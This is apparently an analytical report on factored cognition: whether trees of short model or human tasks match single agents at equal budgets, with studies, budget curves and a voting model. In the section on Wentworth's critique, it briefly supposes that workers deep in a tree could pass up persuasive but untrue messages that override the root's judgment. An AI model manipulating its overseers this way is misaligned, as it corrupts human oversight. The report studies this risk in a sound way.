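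This fits the theory, but the test damaged the model's own reasoning, not a document it had to read. The messages between the team's steps also seem to have stayed intact, so the team kept clean copies of its intermediate results and the single model had none. The test shows that written messages protect a result from later damage, but it didn't measure whether nodes read a long document better than one model does.

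### Teams that use tools

Most work that people give to AI agents involves searching, running programs and reacting to the results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of such tasks. It tested 260 configurations across nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns work and combines the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate with each other. A hybrid team has both an orchestrator and debate between agents. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.

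The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change for the best and worst team on each set of tasks.

| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 0.318 | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 0.629 | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 0.344 | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 0.522 | −2.1% | −14.9% |
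| Planning in Minecraft | 0.568 | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The average change across all tasks and teams was −0.3%, but centralised teams gained 28 percentage points on financial analysis and independent teams lost 40 on planning. In the financial tasks, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third assessed the effect on operations. The planning tasks, set in Minecraft, had no such division. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe took one search and every agent could already see the inventory.

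Kim and colleagues describe all configurations as matched at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but their other figures are hard to reconcile with that. The centralised teams averaged 27.7 turns and the single agents 7.2. The two had almost the same overall success rate, but the single agents had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies that the centralised teams used about three times as many tokens. Yang and Shi also note that the study matched the maximum number of iterations and describes no token limit enforced during each run.

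If the teams did use more tokens, their losses become more convincing, because a team that fails at planning with extra tokens would hardly do better with fewer. Their gains become less convincing, since a single agent with three times its usual budget might have closed part of the gap on financial analysis. That gain is large enough that some of it may well remain with equal token budgets, but we can't tell how much from these results.

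Kim and colleagues also derive a rule of thumb that teams help when a single agent succeeds on less than about 45% of tasks and hurt when it succeeds on more. Part of this pattern could be due to chance. Suppose a single agent and a team both have a true success rate of 50%, and each is tested on 20 tasks, the number per configuration in two of the six sets. If the team scores 50%, it will appear to gain ten points when the single agent happens to score 40%, and to lose ten when the single agent scores 60%. Low single-agent scores will therefore go with apparent gains even though the two systems are equally good.

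Yang and Shi tested the rule in October 2026 on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. They ran about 7,950 conversations with six small models, and a language model played the customer. The single agent handled the whole conversation, while the team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that worked with the database and an adviser on company policy. All calls in a conversation drew on a shared allowance of output tokens. In the main runs, the team's limit was four times the 75th percentile of the single agent's normal use.

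Even with this allowance, the team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the basic technical checks, and tied in the other. The weighted average loss was 28 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 12 to 44. The rule predicted a gain in the two cases where the single agent was clearly below 45%, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without the limit, the team matched the single agent in one of these cases, at 5.5 times the single agent's median token use, and was still ten points behind in the other.

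The match also favoured the team because it didn't count input tokens. In a pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote, and a team has to read much of the same material several times. The team cost 1.4 to 3.1 times as much as the single agent, including the simulated customer. The team's only significant gain in the study was ten points for GPT-5 nano on the airline tasks, which appeared when Yang and Shi changed the model that played the customer.

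A design flaw limits how general the result is. Only the database agent could see the definitions of the database tools, so the orchestrator had to guess how to phrase its orders. About 13% of its orders to change something named a tool that didn't exist, and the database agent carried out only a quarter of such orders exactly as written. Letting the orchestrator see the definitions raised that share to 13 of 18 orders in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the full experiment. A better team of agents might lose by less, although badly phrased sub-questions are a risk in any tree.

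### Anthropic's research system

The best-known result in favour of dividing work among models comes from Anthropic's 2025 account of building a multi-agent research system. A Claude Opus 4 agent that delegated to Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal set of research tasks. One task was to find all the board members of the companies in the S&P 500's information technology sector. The multi-agent system divided the companies among its subagents and found the answers, while the single agent ran its searches one at a time and failed.

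Anthropic did not match token use between its multi-agent system and the single agent. According to a summary by Constellation Research, it reports that ordinary agents use about four times as many tokens as a chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a multi-agent system would use nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic says such systems "work mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". In its analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

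In an equal-cost version, the single agent would get as many total tokens as the team, perhaps split across several runs whose lists of names the experimenter merges. It might still lose, because an agent that looks up hundreds of directors accumulates every page it has read and eventually runs out of context or loses track. Subagents start with empty contexts, so a team can make good use of four times as many tokens where a single agent might not. That would be an advantage of decomposition, but Anthropic's comparison can't separate it from the benefit of using more tokens. The team's weaker subagents make the result more impressive, since a fair comparison would use the same model throughout.

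### Recursive language models

The data processing argument is weakest for long inputs, which also provide the best evidence for decomposition at a similar cost. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) keep a long prompt outside the model, as data in a programming environment. The root model writes code to inspect the text, extract snippets and call itself on them. For example, to find every complaint about late delivery in a year of customer emails, it could search for likely words, send each month's emails to a separate call and combine the resulting lists.

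With GPT-5, the method's median improvement across four long-context tasks was 26% over compaction (in which a model shortens its context by summarising it), 13% over Claude Code, and 130% over a coding agent that could also make sub-calls. Zhang and colleagues report that the costs were comparable and that the method clearly beat GPT-5 reading the prompt directly. It could also handle inputs more than ten times longer than the model's context window, for which a full-context baseline isn't possible.

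A comparable average cost is a looser standard than an enforced limit, but it does rule out the explanation that the result came from spending several times as much. The comparison with compaction also came out as the theory would predict. A summary replaces the original text, so any detail it omits is lost. A recursive model can return to the source whenever an answer from a sub-call looks doubtful, which OpenAI's book summariser could not do.

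The results don't show that delegation alone caused the gain. The coding agent with sub-calls could also delegate but did much worse, so keeping the prompt outside the model and searching it with code must matter a lot. A full-context model with the same search tools would be a harder baseline to beat.

Deeper recursion has so far been less successful. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated the method with the open models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. One level of sub-calls improved accuracy on complex reasoning tasks, but a second level reduced it. On the simple task of finding one fact in a long text, any recursion reduced accuracy. Running time also rose steeply, from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds in one case. The benefit from one level is encouraging, but the factored cognition hypothesis needs trees with many levels.

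### Which systems isolate their workers

Most of these systems do not isolate their workers as a decomposition tree does.

| System | What a worker sees | Isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Tran and Kiela, teams | The whole question, often with other workers' outputs | No |
| Kim and colleagues, teams | The initial task description and the worker's own history, often with messages from others | No |
| Yang and Shi, team | The whole conversation for the orchestrator, a fresh context for each question to the policy adviser | Partly |
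| Anthropic, research system | A task from the lead agent and whatever the subagent finds | Partly |
| Zhang and colleagues, recursive model | A snippet chosen by the calling model, though the root can inspect everything | Mostly |
| EleutherAI, multistep test | The whole expression and all earlier steps | No |
| EleutherAI, branching test | One function to evaluate, the definitions and any values already found | Mostly |

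*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses a stricter design, in which a sub-call starts with only the question its parent wrote. It can answer or make further calls, and only its answer returns to the parent. At every step, the model reads only the part of the work that belongs to the current call. Workers in Ought's trees are supposed to operate in almost exactly this way.

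The lack of isolation affects how much these teams' losses count against factored cognition. When the question is a single sentence, as in Tran and Kiela's experiment, hiding it from the workers saves almost no tokens and takes away useful information. The subtask team lost to the single model even though its workers could see the question, and isolated workers would probably have done worse. This is fairly good evidence against using trees of isolated workers for short factual questions.

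Isolation could help with long documents because each worker has less to read and fewer distractions. An experimenter could test this by running two versions of a recursive model on the same documents, one whose sub-calls see the original question and one whose sub-calls see only their own sub-questions. The baseline would be a full-context model with the same search tools and the same total tokens. If the isolated version beat the baseline, the result would support the factored cognition hypothesis far more directly than a win for a team whose members all know what the others are trying to do.

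## Why accuracy as a function of budget is the key test

In talks in April and May 2018, Ought's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, asked whether a tree of short pieces of work can match what one person achieves by working for a long time on essentially every important task. If so, he also asked whether trees with large enough budgets can surpass every other systematic way of solving problems.

Answering either question requires measuring accuracy at more than one budget. A person becomes more accurate the longer she works, so a tree that recovers her ability has to match her accuracy as her hours increase. Finding out whether a tree overtakes other methods at some large budget also requires comparing them as the budget grows.

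One test Stuhlmüller proposed was a puzzle that people give up on and then suddenly solve in the shower the next day. Solving such a puzzle with a tree in which nobody spends more than 15 minutes would be impressive, but it wouldn't show whether a larger tree could solve a harder puzzle.

### Four trees with the same score at 16 hours

Keep the node limit fixed at ten minutes. Let A(B) be the share of a set of questions that trees answer correctly with a budget of B hours, and S(B) the share that one person working alone answers correctly in the same B hours. For any accuracy *a* that both can reach, the overhead factor is

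r(a) = B_tree(a) / B_solo(a),

where B_tree(a) and B_solo(a) are the smallest budgets at which each reaches *a*. The tree's plateau is the level at which A(B) stops rising, however much anyone spends. Above the plateau the overhead factor is infinite.

The table gives invented results for one person and for four kinds of tree, as percentages of correct answers.

| Hours | One person | Tree with an early plateau | Tree with constant overhead | Tree with exponential overhead | Tree that crosses |
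|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45 | 38 | 30 | 38 | 25 |
| 16 | 60 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 64 | 70 | 46 | 60 | 49 | 65 |
| 256 | 75 | 46 | 70 | 53 | 82 |
| 1,024 | 78 | 46 | 75 | 55 | 92 |

An experimenter who tested only at 16 hours would measure 45% accuracy for each tree and 60% for the person, even though the trees support very different conclusions.

An early plateau counts against the factored cognition hypothesis. One person passes 46% accuracy in less than five hours, while a thousand hours of work split into ten-minute pieces never does. Hiring more workers would not raise the ten-minute plateau. A 30-minute limit still might give a higher one, because the result would apply only to these questions, this node limit and this way of splitting the work.

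With constant overhead, the tree always needs four times as many hours as the person. That would support the hypothesis, because short pieces could then replace long work for a fixed multiple of the hours. It would not be evidence that trees can exceed what a person could do with enough time, but a tree could continue along the same curve for more hours than any real person's career allows. METR's review of capability metrics uses the inverse of this ratio to compare people with AI agents. It notes that the ratio is the same at every score only when one curve is a stretched copy of the other.

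Under exponential overhead, the tree needs 2^h hours to match *h* hours of one person's work. It needs 16 hours to match four hours of solo work, 65,536 to match 16, and about 2 × 10^19 to match 64. The tree can match the person in principle, but nobody could ever supply that many hours. At a budget of four hours, its accuracy is 38%, compared with 30% for the tree with constant overhead, so a small experiment could lead someone to choose the wrong way of splitting questions. At large budgets, its slow improvement is easy to mistake for a plateau, since going from 64 hours to 1,024 adds only six percentage points.

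The tree whose curve crosses the person's starts far behind and overtakes the person at a little over 100 hours. Only a curve of this shape supports the claim that trees can exceed other methods, and it supports the claim only for this one baseline. Stuhlmüller asked about every other systematic approach, so the tree would also have to overtake pooled workers and a full-context model on the same budget.

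### The argument for the curve

The case for treating the budget curve as the main test has four premises:

1. The hypothesis covers trees of any size, and the trees that oversight researchers have in mind are far larger than any that experimenters will run.
2. A result from a small tree therefore bears on the hypothesis only by extrapolation, and the growth of accuracy with budget is the best available basis for extrapolating.
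3. That growth reflects decomposition only if the node limit stays fixed.
4. Almost any method improves at first when it gets more labour, so the tree's growth has to be set against the growth of a baseline on the same budget.

The best evidence would therefore be a tree whose accuracy, at a fixed node limit, keeps rising with budget after the baselines' accuracy has started rising more slowly or stopped rising.

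The fixed node limit is easy to overlook. If an experimenter doubles a tree's budget by giving every worker 20 minutes instead of 10, accuracy will probably rise. But each worker also has longer to read and think, so the gain is little evidence about the effect of adding workers.

Extrapolating the curve to harder questions is the weakest step. The last essay in the series introduced by Harth's (2020) *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition* describes how accuracy could plateau even if every sub-answer were correct. Someone who works alone for a month can ask herself thousands of small questions, each shaped by the previous answer, while a worker at the root of the tree with ten minutes might manage a dozen. As long as a dozen are enough, correct sub-answers produce a correct answer at every level, and deeper trees solve harder questions. Beyond some difficulty, a dozen are too few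 to understand the question, even with perfect help, and adding levels makes no difference. A curve measured on easier questions would not show this plateau.

In his talks, Stuhlmüller suggests delegating the planning too, which is a partial answer. The worker at the root can first ask how best to approach the question, and then ask someone else to carry out the plan. A larger budget for the planning question may produce a very different approach. This should work well when the plan can be completed before the work begins. It works less well when each good question depends on the last answer, because the root worker then has to spend part of the same ten minutes explaining everything learned so far to a new planner. In the school-trip tree, for example, a plan made at the start would still include the unnecessary search for the number of coach seats.

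There is a specific reason to fear a plateau but no proof that one exists. This makes measured curves more valuable, but experimenters should be wary of extrapolating a rising curve to much harder questions.

### If nobody runs the full tree

Supporters of iterated amplification have a good reason not to worry about how much work the full tree would take, because their method never runs it. Stuhlmüller said he was happy with procedures that need exponential amounts of work as long as they gave the right answer, since a trained model would eventually approximate them. If each worker asks two sub-questions and each round of training lets the model replace one more level of the tree, then after 100 rounds the model approximates a tree of about 10^30 workers. The example of exponential overhead takes 65,536 hours, which is one hour doubled 16 times, so 16 rounds might be enough.

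This is a fair answer to a high overhead factor, but only if the training works very well. If a tree needs ten million pieces of work and a model does 90% of them, people still have to do a million. The model has to replace whole branches, and any errors it learns in one round go into the training data for the next.

This reply doesn't help if accuracy plateaus. If trees stop improving at 46%, larger trees give the model no better answers to imitate. Training can smooth out random mistakes, so the model might do a little better than its examples, but it would learn to repeat any mistake that the trees make consistently. Some defenders of the method argue that a tree of ordinary people underestimates the helpers near the top, which are later, more capable versions of the model. But if each version only imitates the tree below it, those helpers are no better than a deep tree of people, and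 any further improvement must come from something other than decomposition.

For iterated amplification, then, the plateau matters much more than the overhead factor. Both matter to anyone who plans to run trees directly, with people or model calls.

### If affordable trees are too small

The decomposition trees that experimenters can run may be too small to show what large ones can do. In a discussion of his series, Harth asked whether iterated amplification might work even if nobody could ever show people with limited time solving the hardest exercise in a textbook they had not read. The researcher summarising the series for a newsletter agreed that it might. He did not expect a small number of people to solve such an exercise without additional tricks, such as storing and reusing answers or automating some of the decomposition, and he doubted that Ought expected it either. He thought Ought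 had picked its tests because success would help to build a case for safety, and that failure would not rule the approach out.

This is a reasonable defence of Ought's choices, but if no failure at a feasible budget counts against the hypothesis, it is hard to see why a success at such a budget should count for much. By the end of the series, its author gave an 85% chance that Ought would never demonstrate anything like the textbook result with people who had at most 30 minutes each. Both sides of the exchange could have accepted that forecast, so a failure would not have settled their disagreement about large trees.

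An experimenter can do better by choosing easier questions. How hard a question is for a tree depends on the ratio of the time one person needs to the time each node gets. With ten-minute nodes, questions that take a person 20, 50, 100 and 200 minutes cover ratios from two to 20. If the overhead factor stays near four across that range, constant overhead becomes more believable. If it rises from two to four to 30, something like exponential overhead is more likely, and the experimenter has learned this without a tree of 10,000 people. The plateau could still lie beyond the last ratio tested, so this only partly answers the objection.

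This objection has much less force for trees of models. If each node reads 1,000 tokens and writes 500, a node costs 3.5 cents at the GPT-6 Astra prices used earlier, and a tree of 10,101 nodes costs about $350. The same tree with 15-minute human workers takes about 2,500 hours. However, models have probably read the textbook, so the experiment needs questions whose answers are not in their training data.

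### If the extra budget only buys more attempts

Suppose each worker has a 2% chance of solving a puzzle alone in ten minutes, and a website confirms correct answers. If the workers work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18% with 10 workers, 55% with 40 and 87% with 100. Accuracy rises with budget even though nobody has split the puzzle into parts.

Something like this may have happened in Ought's relay. In 2022, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth passed on an account from one participant. Players reportedly spent most of their turns catching up with a mostly useless document, until one person, supposedly often the same one, ignored it and solved the whole problem in a single turn. This account is second-hand, and Ought's own report describes some real handovers. But a relay that worked this way would solve more problems with every turn added, and that improvement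 would not be evidence for factored cognition.

Language models can solve more problems just by making more attempts. METR cites work by Brown and colleagues, who found that the share of problems solved by at least one of a model's attempts kept growing as the number of attempts increased over four orders of magnitude. It also cites AlphaCode, a programming model that went from almost 0% to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. Accuracy that keeps rising with budget, even over a wide range, is therefore weak evidence for decomposition whenever something outside the system can recognise the right answer.

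Brown and colleagues found that without an automatic check, the usual ways of choosing among attempts, such as majority voting, level off after several hundred attempts. At ten minutes each, 300 attempts take 50 hours. If a tree is still improving well after a pooled baseline has levelled off, repeated attempts at the whole question can't explain the improvement. The baseline will level off at a different point for people than for models, so the experimenter has to run it at every budget instead of relying on a figure from models.

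A tree may also repeat work inside its nodes, for example by asking three workers the same sub-question and taking a vote. Its gains may still come from decomposition, because splitting a question can make voting work where it would otherwise fail. Most people asked to guess whether coach or train is cheaper might guess wrong, and a larger vote would then make the wrong answer more likely to win. But most people who look up the number of seats in a coach will find the right number, so a vote among them corrects the occasional slip. To test whether splitting has this effect, the experimenter can compare trees that spend their extra budget on repeated nodes with trees that spend it on new sub-questions.

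### Wentworth's case against factoring

Wentworth thinks that people are generally bad at dividing cognitive work and that this is already clear from ordinary working life. He wrote his critique as a deliberately one-sided rant and said his considered views were milder, but the argument is worth taking seriously.

Wentworth's main example is a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expects a business owner who is also a legal expert to write a much better contract than the two of them together. He says the same of a product designer working with an engineer, and of a mortgage seller advising a customer. For centuries, people have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem, but they haven't solved it. He also denies that office politics explains why bureaucracies work badly. He argues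 that most of the people in them are honestly trying to help, but lack good coordination and good ways to pass information between specialists.

An engineer who agreed with him described teams of ten people who constantly had to explain things to each other. A problem with a laser might be best solved by changing an algorithm, but nobody would notice unless one person understood both. The engineer thought that replacing those ten people with 100 who each spent a tenth of the time would wreck the project. In this report's terms, he predicted that cutting the node limit while holding the budget constant would greatly reduce accuracy.

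Wentworth also suggested how larger trees might do worse than small ones. A worker deep in the tree might send up an alarming message for the person at the root instead of an answer. Each worker above has to decide what to pass on, and persuasive messages get passed on whether or not they are true. A larger tree produces more messages to choose from, so the one that reaches the root is likely to be more persuasive. Accuracy would then rise and later fall as the budget grows. He agreed that he would be more hopeful about trees that could test their answers by experiment. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence of this effect in an actual tree.

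One critic replied that groups obviously achieve things that individuals can't, and that the sale value of start-ups rises roughly in line with their number of employees. Wentworth answered that success leads companies to hire, not the other way round. He added that 100 people can do more in a month than one person because they have 100 times as many hours, but factored cognition depends on whether they can do it without anyone doing a large part of the work. He was asking for a comparison that counts labour and enforces a node limit, and comparing companies by size does neither.

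Another commenter guessed, from a handful of mostly programming projects, that a team's output grows with the square root of its size. A hundred people would then do the work of ten, an overhead factor of ten, and 10,000 would do the work of 100, a factor of 100. This falls between constant and exponential overhead and is compatible with Wentworth's examples. For example, a contract that two people write badly in a day might be fine after a week of discussion. His examples are good evidence that dividing work adds a lot of overhead, but he needs them to show that the loss remains however much effort people put in, and they mostly don't show that.

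One researcher gave the most detailed defence, listing differences between companies and trees of models. Copies of one model share a goal, so there is less politics. Developers can work out an elaborate procedure once and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee. And the trees would eventually be much larger than any organisation. Wentworth accepted the point about procedures, but said that if so much depends on them, researchers should make them central to their proposals and test them on people first. He rejected the argument from size, since bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

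They also disagreed about the effect of shared goals. A critic noted that economic theories of inefficiency in organisations mostly assume that people want different things, so the inefficiency might disappear among copies. Wentworth thought the difficulty of passing information would remain. In support, someone described a shared house during the pandemic whose members trusted one another completely but spent hours every week negotiating what each could do. They saved most of that effort by charging each person a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection. The example fits Wentworth's view, but it also shows that a better procedure can remove much of the effort.

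The relay experiment couldn't show which of them was right, because both had expected it to go badly. Before Ought ran it, the researcher who defended trees predicted that a problem he could solve alone in about five hours would take a relay more than 50 times as long, or over 1,500 ten-minute turns. He thought a 45-minute problem was much more feasible, and the four relays that succeeded did take only 1.2 to 2.4 times the estimated solo time. In effect, he predicted that the overhead factor would grow steeply with problem length. Testing this would require running relays or trees on problems of several lengths and measuring the solo time for each, but Ought's problems were nearly all short.

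### Agents ahead at small budgets and behind at large ones

Comparisons of people with AI agents show that the winner can depend on the budget. In RE-Bench, a benchmark from late 2024, agents and human experts attempted the same AI research tasks. METR (2026) cites it, together with the later PaperBench, as evidence that agents outperform people at low budgets and fall behind at high ones. A researcher who tested only short attempts, or only long ones, would have seen one side win and missed the reversal.

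METR turned this pattern into a measure called the expenditure horizon. If s_A(x) is the agent's score after spending *x* dollars and s_H(x) is the human score at the same cost, the horizon is the largest budget at which the agent at least matches the human:

sup {x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}.

The measure uses the whole curve, so nobody has to choose one budget in advance. It has no finite value if the agent stays ahead at every budget.

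METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time on fixed hardware. Contributors had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that another 1% improvement would take a human roughly 16 hours, or $2,500, based on interviews with two contributors and estimates by a language model. It then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of their experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero, because their apparent gains turned out to be noise when METR reran their solutions. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

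Those numbers depend heavily on the human curve, which METR estimated rather than measured. The table gives the numbers for the two best models under other assumptions.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed human cost changes the horizon of Opus 4.8 by a factor of 120, and at the lowest assumed cost the two models' ranking reverses. METR says the ranking is roughly preserved and defends the method as a way to summarize a curve in one number, which seems fair as long as nobody relies on the dollar figure. The comparison also leaves out the human contributors' spending on computing, which they reported as $3,000 to $4,000 each and which is small compared with the value of their time.

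Even if an agent beats a person for $1,000, running it twice doesn't double the gain. METR explains this with a model in which improvements are like apples at different heights. The agent quickly picks the low ones, leaving none for a second run, while people are slower but can reach higher. Decomposition trees could run into the same limit if short nodes can only find certain kinds of idea. A second tree would then mostly repeat the first, and accuracy would plateau despite the extra spending.

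For factored cognition, the hoped-for crossing is in the opposite direction, with the tree starting behind one person and overtaking as the budget grows. The tree should start behind because it spends much of a small budget on writing questions and reading answers, and it may never overtake. The useful number is therefore the budget above which the tree stays ahead, which was a little over 100 hours in the invented example. METR warns that a crossing point is unstable when the two curves have similar slopes, and that would apply here too. If the tree and the person both gain about five points each time the budget doubles, an error of five points in either curve moves the crossing by far more than one doubling.

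## A mathematical model of when larger trees help

Each extra node in a tree can introduce another error. If each step of a task succeeds 99% of the time and a single mistake spoils the result, the chance of completing 100 steps correctly is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps, it is about 0.004%. A larger tree is more accurate only if something corrects errors faster than the extra nodes add them.

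### How errors accumulate

The same arithmetic applies to any tree in which every node has to be right. The two-level version of Ought's thought experiment has 10,101 workers. If each is right 99% of the time, the chance that none of them makes a mistake is about 10^−44. For that chance to be 50%, each worker could make only one mistake in about 14,600 questions.

Most trees can tolerate some mistakes. If the worker in the school-trip tree had missed the group discount, the train would have come to $4,800, still less than the $5,600 for the coaches. Multiplying the success rates also assumes that errors are independent. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), which splits a tax decision into five required subtasks, notes that real accuracy can be higher than the product when errors cluster on the same hard cases, and lower when they are spread out or when handoffs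 add new ones. For example, two steps that are each right 90% of the time are both right 81% of the time if their errors are independent, 90% if they always fail together and 80% if they never do.

Splitting a piece of work raises the success rate only if the smaller pieces are reliable enough to make up for their number. Replacing a step that is 90% reliable with two that are each 97% reliable raises the success rate to 94%. If the two new steps are each only 94% reliable, it falls to 88%.

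Anchan and Sen (2026) model this trade-off for language models in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*. A single agent makes more mistakes as its context fills up, while a series of fresh agents loses some information at every handoff. In their illustration, an agent checks a ledger one transaction at a time, and its error rate rises from about 1% at the start to 5% at the 22nd transaction and 19% at the 100th. Using a fresh agent for each transaction would keep the error rate at about 1%, but each handoff would add a 2% risk. With these invented figures, splitting starts to help at about 22 transactions.

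They then measured both effects for one model on a ledger task and predicted that agents handling five transactions each would overtake a single agent at ten transactions. The split version won at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. This is good evidence that the benefit of fresh contexts can outweigh handoff losses on long tasks, but they tested nothing shorter than 20 transactions, so they did not observe the predicted crossover.

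### The gain from one level of voting

The usual way to correct errors is to ask several workers and take a vote. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) analyses a tree made entirely of such votes. The workers at the bottom all answer the same two-choice question, and each is right slightly more often than chance. In the simplest version, each node above them takes three workers' answers and passes on the majority answer. The next level does the same with those answers, and so on up to the root.

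It helps to measure accuracy by its distance from chance. Let the edge, μ, be the probability of a right answer minus the probability of a wrong one. A worker who is right 55% of the time has an edge of 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. If each of three independent workers is right with probability *p*, their majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

Substituting p = (1 + μ)/2 and converting the result back into an edge gives

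new edge = (3μ − μ³)/2.

When μ is small, μ³ is negligible, so the vote multiplies the edge by 1.5, which is the gain per level. If three workers are each right 55% of the time, their majority vote is right about 57.5% of the time, and the majority of three such votes is right about 61% of the time. A weak signal grows as it moves up the tree if the gain is above 1 and fades if the gain is below 1.

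A tree with *d* levels of voting has N = 3^d workers at the bottom. While the edge remains small, the root's edge is

μ × 1.5^d = μ × N^s, where s = ln(1.5)/ln(3) ≈ 0.37.

The growth exponent *s* measures how much the tree gains from extra workers. Multiplying the number of workers by 27 adds three levels to the tree and makes the edge about 3.4 times as large.

A single majority vote among all the workers would be more efficient than a tree of smaller votes. With 81 workers who are each right 55% of the time, four levels of three-way votes give 74% accuracy, while a single vote gives about 82%. The single vote's margin above 50% initially grows with the square root of the number of workers, an exponent of 0.5, and Liu and colleagues prove that no tree of majority votes can have a higher exponent.

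The tree loses accuracy because it discards the size of each majority. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) calculates this loss for nine workers who are each wrong 20% of the time. A single vote among all nine is wrong in 1.96% of cases, and a tree of three-way votes in 3.02%. If the three groups cast two, two and zero votes for "yes", the tree answers "yes" by two groups to one, although only four of the nine workers voted for it. If each group sends its vote count instead of its verdict, the tree always gives the same answer as the single vote.

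### Lost messages and shared errors

Messages between nodes can also reverse the answer. Liu and colleagues describe this with a fidelity γ, equal to 1 minus twice the probability of a reversal. A fidelity of 0.9 means that 5% of answers are reversed, and 0.6 means that 20% are. Each message multiplies the edge by γ before the vote multiplies it by 1.5, so the gain per level is 1.5γ.

At a fidelity of 0.9, the gain is 1.35 and the growth exponent falls from 0.37 to 0.27. At a fidelity of 0.6, the gain is 0.9. The table shows the root's accuracy when the workers at the bottom are right 55% of the time.

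| Levels of voting | Workers at the bottom | Perfect messages | Fidelity 0.9 | Fidelity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 55.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 2 | 9 | 61.1% | 59.0% | 54.0% |
| 4 | 81 | 73.7% | 66.1% | 53.3% |
| 6 | 729 | 92.3% | 77.1% | 52.6% |
| 8 | 6,561 | 99.9% | 89.9% | 52.1% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 100.0% | 97.3% | 51.7% |

In the last column, 59,049 workers do worse than one. Each level loses more accuracy through its messages than it recovers through its votes, so adding levels pushes the root's accuracy towards 50%. This is worse than any of the four curve shapes in the earlier example, because accuracy falls as the budget grows. Three-way votes can sustain a weak signal only if fidelity is above two-thirds, which means that fewer than one answer in six arrives reversed.

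Even with a gain above 1, accuracy levels off below 100%. At a fidelity of 0.9, it levels off at about 99% because the last set of messages still contains errors. At 0.7, the gain is 1.05, just enough for the signal to grow, and accuracy levels off at 77%. Adding workers beyond that point would not raise accuracy, though clearer messages would.

A message that passes through several workers without a vote only gets worse. After seven handoffs at a fidelity of 0.9, less than half of the original edge is left. This applies only when nobody adds new evidence along the way, so it doesn't describe a relay whose players solve parts of the problem.

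Workers may also share errors. In the model, with probability ρ the three answers at a node are copies of one another, and voting on copies achieves nothing. The gain per level becomes

γ × (ρ + 1.5(1 − ρ)).

At a fidelity of 0.9, the signal still grows unless ρ exceeds about 0.78. At a fidelity of 0.7, which is barely enough for the signal to grow with independent workers, the signal fades if ρ exceeds 1/7.

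This treatment of shared errors is too optimistic for language models. If messages are perfect, the formula gives a gain above 1 for any ρ below 1, so a deep enough tree always reaches the right answer. This happens because the mathematical model draws the shared errors separately at each node, so errors in one branch can still cancel those in another. Copies of a language model may share a misconception in every branch. On the affected questions, their edge is then negative, and each level of voting makes it more negative.

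Krishnamaneni and Kurni's calculation includes a failure that affects all the workers at once. If every worker's error rate rises from 20% to 80% in 10% of cases, the single vote's error rate rises from 1.96% to 11.57%, and the tree's from 3.02% to 12.42%. The shared failure adds more than 9 percentage points to each error rate, while using the tree instead of the single vote adds about 1. Real models can also lose accuracy in a vote. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that a vote over five answers scored 56.7% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 70.0% for a single model. It attributes the drop to problems that the model usually gets wrong. The difference is only four problems if the test had its usual 30.

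### When a tree of votes beats one agent

A growing signal does not by itself justify a tree, because a single agent would also improve with more budget. Liu and colleagues assume that while an agent's edge is small, it is proportional to *x*^β, where *x* is the agent's budget and β describes how quickly extra thinking helps. An agent that needs 32 times the budget to double its edge has β = 0.2, since 32^0.2 = 2.

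Their rule is that, before accuracy starts to level off, a tree can beat one agent on the same budget if

s > β.

The tree's edge then grows faster with budget than the agent's, so the tree eventually overtakes the agent. If β is 0.5 or more, no tree of majority votes can satisfy this rule, however clear its messages are.

Suppose that messages have a fidelity of 0.9 and a length of 100 tokens, and that 81 workers spend 820 tokens each and are right 55% of the time. Four levels of voting need 120 messages. Each is written once and read once, which takes 24,000 tokens, so the tree uses about 90,000 tokens and is right 66% of the time. One agent with 90,000 tokens is less accurate than the tree if β is 0.2 (63%) and more accurate if β is 0.3 (just over 70%). The tree's growth exponent of 0.27 lies between these two values of β.

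The 820 tokens per worker come from a formula in the paper for dividing the budget. If *c* is the cost of messages per worker, which is 300 tokens here, the best amount of thinking for each worker is

βc/(s − β).

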